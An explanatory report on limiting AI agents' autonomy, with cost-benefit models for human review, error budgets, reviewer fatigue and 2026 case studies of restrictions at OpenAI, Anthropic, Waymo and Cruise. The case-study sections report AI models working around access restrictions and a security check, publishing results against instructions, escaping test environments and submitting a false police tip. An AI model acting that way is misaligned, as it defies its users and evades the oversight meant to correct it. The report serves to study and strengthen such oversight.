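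The shop's refund agent probably falls outside all of these laws, but others may still apply. If the agent reveals a European customer's address to a stranger, EU data protection law generally gives the shop 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The employee who grades the incident therefore needs to record the date and hour when somebody first noticed it.

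## Turning the error record into limits on autonomy

An *autonomy limit* is a rule on which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. The online shop now has estimates of how often its agent fails at each kind of task and how much harm those failures do. It can combine the two to decide which actions an employee should check before the agent takes them and which the agent shouldn't take at all.

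### The available limits

The shop can choose from at least six limits, listed here from loosest to tightest.

| Limit | How it would work for refunds | Harm that can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone, audit later | Employees check a random sample each week | Any wrong refund, until an audit finds it |
| Act alone under a cap | The payment tool rejects refunds above $100 | Many small losses |
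| Approval for some actions | An employee approves refunds above $100 | Small losses, and large ones the employee misses |
| Approval for every action | An employee approves each refund | Whatever the employee misses |
| Propose only | The agent drafts a refund and an employee enters it | Bad advice that the employee follows |
| Suspension | The agent loses access to the payment tool | None from its refunds, but customers wait longer |

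Published autonomy scales look similar. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, has four levels. At the lowest, a person reviews every action the agent proposes, and at the highest, the agent acts and people may audit it afterwards. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels and distinguishes what an organisation allows an agent to do from what the agent can do. It calls for stronger justification as actions become harder to reverse.

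The shop should set a limit for each action, because a single limit for the whole agent would be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. If it required approval for everything because of the wrongly closed accounts, employees would have to check 100,000 cases a month, many of them questions about delivery dates. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, from reversible ones such as writing an internal note to irreversible ones such as completing a payment. They argue that an unsupervised agent that can only read records is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

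Some products already work this way. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. A person has to approve any command that looks suspicious, even if they have approved similar ones before.

IMDA also advises companies to build limits into the tools, especially for risky actions, instead of relying on instructions to the model. A payment tool that rejects refunds above $100 will still block them when the agent ignores its prompt. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed a checkpoint between every decision by a financial agent and its execution. The proposal is not regulatory guidance. The shop must also decide what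 happens when nobody is available to approve an action. IMDA recommends refusing by default, so a closure requested at midnight would wait until morning.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if it prevents more harm than it costs in employees' time:

Net saving per action = (failure rate × loss per failure × share of failures caught) − cost of a review

Suppose a review costs $1.50 and catches 70% of failures. The shop's estimates, which include failures that nobody reported, are as follows.

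| | Refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Failures a month | 500 | 10 |
| Average loss per failure | $40 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per action | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Loss prevented by a review | $0.70 | $2.80 |
| Net saving per action | −$0.80 | $1.30 |

Closures need approval and refunds do not, because reviews would prevent $14,000 of losses a month in either case, but reviewing every closure would cost $7,500 and reviewing every refund would cost $30,000. Failure counts and total losses are not enough to make this decision. Failed refunds are 50 times as common as failed closures, yet each kind of failure costs $20,000 a month.

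Better reviewers wouldn't change the answer for refunds, because even one who caught every failure would save only $1.00 per refund, less than a review costs.

At a failure rate of 2.5%, a review pays for itself once the loss from a failure exceeds $1.50 ÷ (0.70 × 0.025), or about $86. If large refunds fail as often as small ones and the whole payment is at risk, the shop should require approval for refunds above roughly that amount. The $400 refund for the broken lamp would then have needed an employee's approval.

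The estimate for closures comes from only ten failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.37%. Requiring approval pays for itself if the rate is above 0.107%, as it is across nearly all of that range. Requiring approval would cost the shop a net 16 cents per closure if the rate were 0.10%, while going without it would cost a net $3.65 per closure if the rate were 0.37%.

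This calculation treats each mistake as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers agents whose unreviewed errors feed into later actions, which makes each error more costly as the agent's freedom grows. If c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is:

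a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

The formula applies when h is smaller than c and the answer is between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%, so people should review the other 22%. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. One customer's refund seldom affects another's, so the shop can use the simpler calculation. It would need the longer one if the agent wrote notes and relied on them in later cases.

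### Checking that reviewers still read

Requiring approval for closures is no longer worthwhile if reviewers catch fewer than 37.5% of the failures, which could happen if the shop gave them too much to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions, keeps clicking, and lets a harmful one through. A reviewer with only five requests would have read each one carefully.

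If the shop added refunds to the queue, its employees would have 25,000 approvals a month instead of 5,000. Suppose their catch rate fell from 70% to 35% as a result. A closure review would then prevent $1.40 of harm but cost $1.50, so reviewing closures would no longer be worthwhile.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff. The company should also decide in advance which actions need approval, because people disagree about risk. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52).

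IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people approve requests and how often they override the agent, since fast approvals and few overrides can indicate rubber-stamping. But the override rate is hard to interpret when failures are rare, because at a failure rate of 0.2%, even a perfect reviewer would reject only one closure in 500.

The shop can test reviewers better by planting 50 wrongful closures in the queue and blocking them from taking effect. If reviewers catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, so even the low end is well above 37.5%.

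Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests, and they classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that people approve nearly everything by reflex. They also note that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way to stop safely may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive supervisor.

### Three rules for tightening a limit

The shop also needs a rule for when to tighten a limit. One option is to recalculate the expected loss each month and require approval wherever approval would save more than it costs.

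Another is an *error budget*, which comes from site reliability engineering, Google's method of running large online services. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, managers set a reliability target, and the budget is the amount of failure the target permits. Engineers may release new software while some of the budget remains. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service with a target of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks, which gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again.

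*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the idea to agents by counting wrong decisions against the budget. An agent gets more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and needs more human review as it runs out. The paper's three studies cover published failures, available tools and public deployments, but none tests whether adjusting autonomy this way reduces harm.

A single budget for all the shop's actions would hide the most serious failures. With a target of 97.5% for refunds and closures together, the shop could have 625 failures a month. It had 510, so the agent would qualify for more freedom despite closing ten accounts wrongly. Separate budgets work better. The agent would meet a 97% target for refunds, with 500 failures out of the 600 allowed, but miss a 99.9% target for closures, which allows only five failures, because it had ten.

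Under the third option, a fixed gate, one severe incident is enough to restrict the action that caused it.

| Rule | Refunds | Closures | Rare catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | No approval | Approval | Depends on a probability that the shop can't measure |
| Separate error budgets | Within budget | Over budget | Counts as one failure |
| Fixed gate | No approval unless a severe incident occurs | Approval after the first severe incident | Restricts the agent only after the harm |

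None of them works well for catastrophes. Suppose the agent can export customer records, a wrongful export could cost $5 million, and the agent has made 3,000 exports without a mistake. At the observed failure rate of zero, the expected loss is zero and requiring approval looks wasteful. But by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $5,000 per export. An error budget wouldn't help, because it counts a leak of every customer's address the same as a misquoted delivery date.

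Google contrasts an address book app that fails to show some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. It says taking the whole service down would be appropriate in the second case. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

The shop should therefore set limits on catastrophic actions before anything goes wrong, based on the possible harm listed in its records. It could restrict each export to ten customers or remove the export tool. Approval alone would not be enough, because reviewers miss 30% of failures.

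The usual complaint about using a fixed gate for severe but not catastrophic harm, that it overreacts to bad luck, is partly right. Suppose managers would accept one severe incident per million cases from actions the agent takes alone, and the gate trips after a single incident. An agent with exactly that incident rate has a 9.5% chance of tripping the gate in any month of 100,000 cases, and a 70% chance of tripping it at least once in a year. If the agent's incident rate is ten times higher, the monthly chance is 63%.

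Waiting for two incidents in a month would cut false alarms from 9.5% to 0.5%, but the gate would then catch the worse agent in only 26% of months. A better remedy is to keep the gate and make the first response cheap. Suppose a severe incident involves a change of delivery address, which the agent makes 4,000 times a month. Requiring approval for these changes for two weeks would cost about $3,000 and give engineers time to replay the case, so the shop would lose little if they found a harmless explanation.

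Google Cloud describes a graded response of this kind. The first warning only alerts the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The engineers block releases when a service has used up its 30-day error budget and nobody has found the root cause. If the 90-day budget runs out too, the matter goes to senior executives. An isolated outage with a known cause therefore need not stop releases.

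### Faults that a list of inputs can't contain

The best limit also depends on whether the agent fails on the same requests every time, like the steady agent in the repeated tests, or unpredictably, like the erratic one. Suppose it always closes the wrong account when a customer has two accounts under one email address, and ten such requests arrive each month. The shop can bar the agent from handling those customers, which prevents all ten failures, and lose almost nothing.

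Suppose instead that every closure has a 0.2% chance of going wrong. The shop would still see about ten failures a month, but a list of the requests that failed in May would be useless in June because the agent would fail on different ones. Employees would have to check all 5,000 closures, at a cost of $7,500, to stop about seven failures.

For intermittent faults, the shop needs a safeguard that applies to every closure. It could run the agent twice and close the account only if both runs agree. If every run has an independent 0.2% chance of failure, both runs would be wrong only once in 250,000 closures. The gain is smaller if the risk is uneven. If 100 requests a month each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the double check would still allow an average of one wrongful closure a month. The double check would not protect the customers with two accounts, because both runs would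 make the same mistake.

Making the action reversible reduces the loss from both kinds of fault. The shop could keep a closed account intact for seven days and email the customer a link to restore it. If that reduced the average loss from $2,000 to $100, the expected loss would be 20 cents per closure. A review would prevent only 14 cents of that loss, so the shop could stop requiring approvals.

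### Lifting a limit

Restoring an agent's autonomy should be a separate decision from restricting it, because it needs different evidence. One wrongful closure may justify requiring approvals immediately, since a delay could harm more customers. Two weeks without another incident are not enough to show that anyone has fixed the fault.

Error budgets can blur this difference. Under a four-week budget like Thurgood's, an incident stops counting after four weeks whether or not engineers have fixed its cause. Thurgood guards against this by requiring a postmortem review after any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. The review must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. Telukunta and colleagues tie autonomy directly to the remaining budget, so a refilled budget would automatically restore autonomy.

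Lifting a restriction because harm has fallen is risky, since a restriction lowers harm without improving the agent. In the first month of approvals, the shop's agent again tries to close ten accounts wrongly. Reviewers stop seven of the closures, and the other three reach customers. The loss falls from $20,000 to $6,000, and three failures are within the budget of five. If the shop counts only the harm customers suffered, it will lift the restriction, have ten wrongful closures the next month and reimpose the restriction.

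The seven failures that reviewers caught must therefore stay in the count as near misses. The shop can also estimate the total number of failures by dividing the seven catches by the 70% catch rate, which gives ten. Hsu and colleagues follow the same principle in their tests. In their example, a coding agent fails if it attempts a catastrophic action, even if a safeguard blocks it.

The amount of evidence the shop needs depends on the failure rate it will accept. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures are wrongful, it needs about 30,000 clean cases by the rule of three, which is six months of closures. A case is clean only if the agent did not propose a wrongful closure, even one that was stopped before it took effect. If reviewers would notice only 70% of the failures and the rest would go undetected, the requirement rises to about 43,000 cases.

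Six months of reviews would cost $45,000. If the repair had already cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, the agent would propose about three wrongful closures in that time, and reviewers would prevent about $4,200 of harm. It would cost much less to show only that the failure rate is below 0.107%, the point below which reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. That would take about 2,800 closures without a failure, or 17 days' worth.

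The shop could use the gap between those two numbers to relax the limit in stages. After 2,800 clean closures, it could let the agent handle a random half of closures alone and have employees check those accounts the next morning. The shop could then restore most wrongly closed accounts within a day, which would keep those failures at moderate severity. This is close to Principle 10 of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), under which autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default" as agents demonstrate reliability.

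The count of clean cases starts again with each new version of the agent. Hsu and colleagues build this into their profiles, documents that record what a particular agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits. Their two sample profiles expire after a month, or sooner if the model or its tools change significantly. When a profile expires, the company's risk managers make a new decision about the agent.

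### Minimum results set before testing

The same standards can govern an agent's first release. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to live use, much as aircraft systems need certification. They also want the requirements to rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable on its own. They warn that companies could game the scores, or use good ones to justify releasing an agent too early.

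Hsu and colleagues call such minimum results *floors* and say that evaluators should set them before the tests begin. An agent that misses even one floor can't get a profile, however good its average. For an agent that helps a bank investigate suspicious transactions, the floors include no invented facts in its reports and no attempt to contact a customer.

The shop could require each version to get at least 97% of refunds right and wrongly close no accounts in 3,000 simulated requests. A version that got 99% of refunds right but wrongly closed one account would fail.

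The profiles are still a working draft. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile them for real agents, and that nobody has yet established which patterns in approval logs show careful review. So it is too early to know whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents.

Surveys suggest that companies are becoming more cautious about letting agents act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's results for changes to live software. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

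Some of that caution may come from experience. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. Plumb notes that the two surveys covered separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, so the drop may not reflect companies in general. The 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes, as they would if they set a limit for each action.

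### Who sets the prices and who reports the failures

The decision about closures depends on the $2,000 that the shop chose to assign to each wrongful closure. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a formula for choosing how much freedom to give coding agents, which weighs the value of their work against money, expected losses and human attention. It describes the weights as "organizational policy, not universal constants", and the same is true of severity weights.

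A formula can make such a judgement look like a measurement, but a manager who refuses to set a price and leaves closures without approval has still implicitly decided that preventing the harm isn't worth $1.50 per review. The shop can make the choice easier to challenge by publishing the point at which the decision would change. For closures, approval is worth the money if a wrongful closure costs more than $1,071, so two managers who put that cost at $1,500 and $5,000 would both require approval.

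The shop should be particularly careful when it prices harm to customers. It pays for a wrong refund itself, but a customer bears much of the cost of a closed account, so the shop has a reason to set that price too low. It could ask affected customers what the closure cost them, or have someone outside the team that runs the agent set the price.

Limits that depend on reported failures also give people a reason not to report them. If employees stopped recording half of the ten wrongful closures, the count would fall to five, which is within budget. The dashboard would look the same as if the problem had been fixed. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies and vendors have an incentive to describe their agents favourably.

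Google tries to reduce the fear of reporting. According to O'Reilly, Google's postmortems are blameless and aim to expose faults so that engineers can fix them. Thurgood's policy states that it is "not intended to serve as a punishment", and presents a halt to releases as permission to concentrate on reliability. Miscategorizing errors can hide failures by making the budget look healthy, and the policy requires the team to work on reliability in that case too.

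The shop should extend the same protection to its reviewers. Planted errors and approval times can show which reviewers miss failures. Reviewers who expect punishment may try to look vigilant by rejecting good requests, or find ways to spot the tests. Hsu and colleagues say such measurements need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The shop could use the results to reduce workloads and improve the approval screen.

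Even a well-meaning team will still have some of this incentive, so some of the evidence should come from sources the agent's team doesn't control. Google measures reliability with a monitoring system instead of leaving it to the developers who want to release software. The shop could have its accountants compare a random sample of closures with customers' original messages each month. If they skip a month, the approvals should stay in place, because otherwise the easiest way to get more freedom for the agent would be to stop looking for its mistakes.

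## Cases in which incidents led to restrictions

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the state of California each restricted an AI system after incidents that had caused little actual harm.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and was allowing limited internal use under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

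In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Participants in the benchmark it was working on were asked to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results to the website instead of Slack. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so.

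Earlier models had usually stopped at such restrictions and gone back to the user. Evaluations designed for shorter tasks gave little warning that a later model would keep trying.

OpenAI found the incidents itself because it was monitoring the model's use. It quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The submission contained a useful training technique, so little harm followed. If it had contained customers' data, closing it would have been too late to keep that data private.

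Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that are acceptable individually can together lead to an unacceptable result.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

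This evidence is hard to weigh without counts. If the replays had included 40 serious attempts and the safeguards had caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat an action when a situation is replayed, so a clean replay may only mean that the model didn't try. And like any regression test, the replays reveal little about new kinds of failure.

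The severity judgement is debatable too. One missed action was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no actual harm. The shop's rule for possible harm, however, doesn't count a lucky timeout as a safeguard, so the shop would have graded the command by what it could have stopped. The grade might still have been low, since the command could affect only one machine. OpenAI did not publish separate grades for actual and possible harm.

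### Catching attempts or preventing them

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candid report, but objected to its evidence for restoring access. OpenAI reported mainly that it now caught more such actions, while Mowshowitz had hoped to read that the model rarely attempted them. Mowshowitz also doubted that forgotten instructions were the real problem, because the model seemed to put finishing its task above what the user clearly wanted. If developers fix only the latest symptom, that tendency will remain as models get better at avoiding monitors.

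Suppose a model makes 100 serious attempts a month and a new monitor raises the catch rate from 60% to 95%. The number that get through falls from 40 to 5. If the next model makes 1,000 attempts a month, the same catch rate will let 50 through, more than the 40 missed before the new monitor. A more capable model might also evade the monitor more often.

OpenAI changed the model as well as its surroundings. It reports that the memory training kept the model aligned for longer, and that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. But it doesn't give the rate of attempts before and after the changes, the figure that would best answer the objection.

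OpenAI argues more broadly that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never fully match real use. It concludes that developers should start with limited, monitored access, stop when problems appear, and expand access only after fixing them. Mowshowitz agrees that small steps provide early warnings, but thinks developers should use those warnings to correct the model's underlying motivation.

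The incidents support OpenAI's claim that limited use can reveal failures that evaluations miss. They are weaker evidence that limited use is safe, because the model published its result before anyone stopped it.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

On July 23, Anthropic began the transcript search that found Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. After finding transcripts that day in which Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations without waiting to establish how much harm the models had done.

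Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the measures in place when those evaluations resumed. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. It also asked outside evaluators to verify their network settings before each evaluation and to tell the model explicitly what was off limits.

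Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. It restarted most of them after several weeks but kept the hardest cases closed until employees could review each one. In earlier checks, however, human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

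In September, Anthropic published results from simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even the lower rate would leave many attempts for monitors to catch. Anthropic found that its new live monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but warned that models may behave differently in the real world.

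Anthropic's assessment of the incidents had become more severe by then. On July 30 it had described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after studying the transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it called the incidents serious. A company that must grade an incident quickly should therefore label the grade provisional, especially if the grade relies on the model's explanation.

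Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

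One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

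The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They complained about the delay, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's August account of its security work helps to explain how such an action could go unnoticed. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

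The tip predates the July pause by five days, so it is not evidence that the measures Anthropic added later had failed.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The restriction covered more kinds of evaluation than the July pause, even though the incidents were milder. However, it allowed evaluations to continue offline, while the July pause had stopped cybersecurity evaluations completely.

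Possible harm explains the decision better than actual harm does, if the impact was as small as Anthropic judged. A model that picks its own tasks on random web pages could fill in almost any public form, including one that sends an ambulance or accuses a real person of a crime. The spam filter happened to stop one false tip, but other websites may not have one.

Anthropic's doubts about its monitoring probably mattered too. *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (claudenews, 2026), a short blog post based on an article in The Verge, reports that the company could not yet trust its security and monitoring measures to catch this behaviour reliably. If the account is right, Anthropic had to allow for harmful submissions it had missed as well as those it had found. The involvement of government agencies and the earlier incidents may also have made the company more cautious.

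Anthropic's July precedent suggests that, before reconnecting evaluations to the web, it should require monitors that block unwanted actions and tests of how often the model attempts them. Anthropic could test the monitors on forms by building copies of real websites and counting the improper submissions that the monitors miss. While the restriction lasts, Anthropic may miss problems that occur only on live websites, because offline tests are less like real use.

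### Waymo on California's freeways

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Long Beach Post, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Another driver filmed it, and the video spread on social media, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

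California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, said that their freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The DMV therefore judged severity by what could have happened to the workers.

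The history of the problem strengthened the DMV's case. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and the company had accepted restrictions and made corrections. According to a TechCrunch report linked by KQED, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to address the fault. Cars entered another closure less than six months after the May incidents, which is good evidence that the repair was incomplete.

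The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It doesn't cover city streets. Waymo then went further than the order required by also pausing freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those three cities, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County as the areas where the company had offered freeway driving. The pause was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

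Waymo's overall safety record looks much better. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This doesn't contradict the DMV's decision, because the three cars that entered the closure injured nobody, so even a later version of the analysis would not count them.

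An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of the miles were on freeways, human drivers had the same injury rate everywhere, and Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers on freeways. The overall reduction would still be 82% if the cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on other roads.

Three harmless entries also don't show that entering a closure is safe. If they were independent, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 63%, the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three. They probably weren't independent, because the same closure caused errors in all three cars.

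The best argument against the restriction is that passengers may switch to human drivers. If the 82% figure also held on freeways, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on journeys where Waymo's cars would have 18. The restriction could then prevent a rare accident at a construction site while increasing the number of ordinary crashes. To judge that trade-off, we would need separate crash figures for freeways and an estimate of how many passengers would switch rather than take a slower Waymo ride on city streets.

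The DMV said it would keep the restriction until Waymo showed that it had taken effective corrective action. Because the June repair didn't last, the evidence should include road closures that the engineers didn't use to design the new repair. Waymo could test the cars with different arrangements of cones, signs and work vehicles, then drive them past real road closures with a person ready to take over. Each time that person takes over should count as a failure, for the same reason that the shop counts closures its reviewers stopped.

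### The suspension of Cruise

California had restricted a robotaxi company more severely three years earlier. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car normally pulled over after side impacts.

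On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging, and officials learned of it from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the full video.

Cruise lost all driverless operation in the state, while Waymo lost access only to freeways. The actual harm was much worse in the Cruise case because the pedestrian was seriously injured, but the dispute over the video also mattered. A regulator relies on a company's records to decide which activities are safe, and if it can't trust them, it has little basis for restricting one activity and allowing the rest.

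Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision, but the repair was not enough to restore its driverless service. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

According to Sierra Daily News, California has since updated its rules to let emergency officials temporarily close an area to driverless cars. A company whose cars enter a closed area may have its permit restricted or suspended. The rules also require companies to report more data, which should make it easier to check what they say.

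### Exposure and the choice of decision-maker

As with the shop's refunds, total use is a poor measure of exposure in all four cases.

| Case | Actual harm | More useful measure of exposure | Who imposed the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Result published against instructions | Long tasks in which the model met a restriction | Developer |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | "Minimal", in Anthropic's judgement | Evaluation runs that used live websites | Developer |
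| Waymo, November 2026 | No injuries or collisions at the closure | Freeway construction closures that the cars approached | Regulator |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Serious injury to a pedestrian | Collisions after which the car had to decide whether to move | Regulator |

Even with the right measure, the range of possible error rates may be wide. Suppose Waymo's cars had approached 2,000 freeway closures since the June repair and had mishandled one. The estimated error rate would be 1 in 2,000, but the 95% interval would be about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. The DMV would still have to decide what rate was acceptable where people were working on the road.

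OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar problem with internal use of their models, because thousands of uneventful sessions are weak evidence of what a model will do when it encounters a restriction.

Developers can usually act first because they hold the transcripts and control access. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its search began, while the DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure. But developers lose useful work when they pause a system. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said that taking down the long-running model had slowed the company's own research. This loss gives developers a reason to grade incidents leniently and restore access early.

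A regulator doesn't have that incentive, but it may be too cautious because the public can blame it for an accident involving a car it allowed on the road, while nobody can identify the passengers a safer car would have protected. It also knows less about the system than the company does.

An independent investigator can reduce some of these problems. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information about the earlier incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Such an investigator could check the severity grades and the evidence for lifting a restriction, but Anthropic would still make the final decision about its own evaluations.
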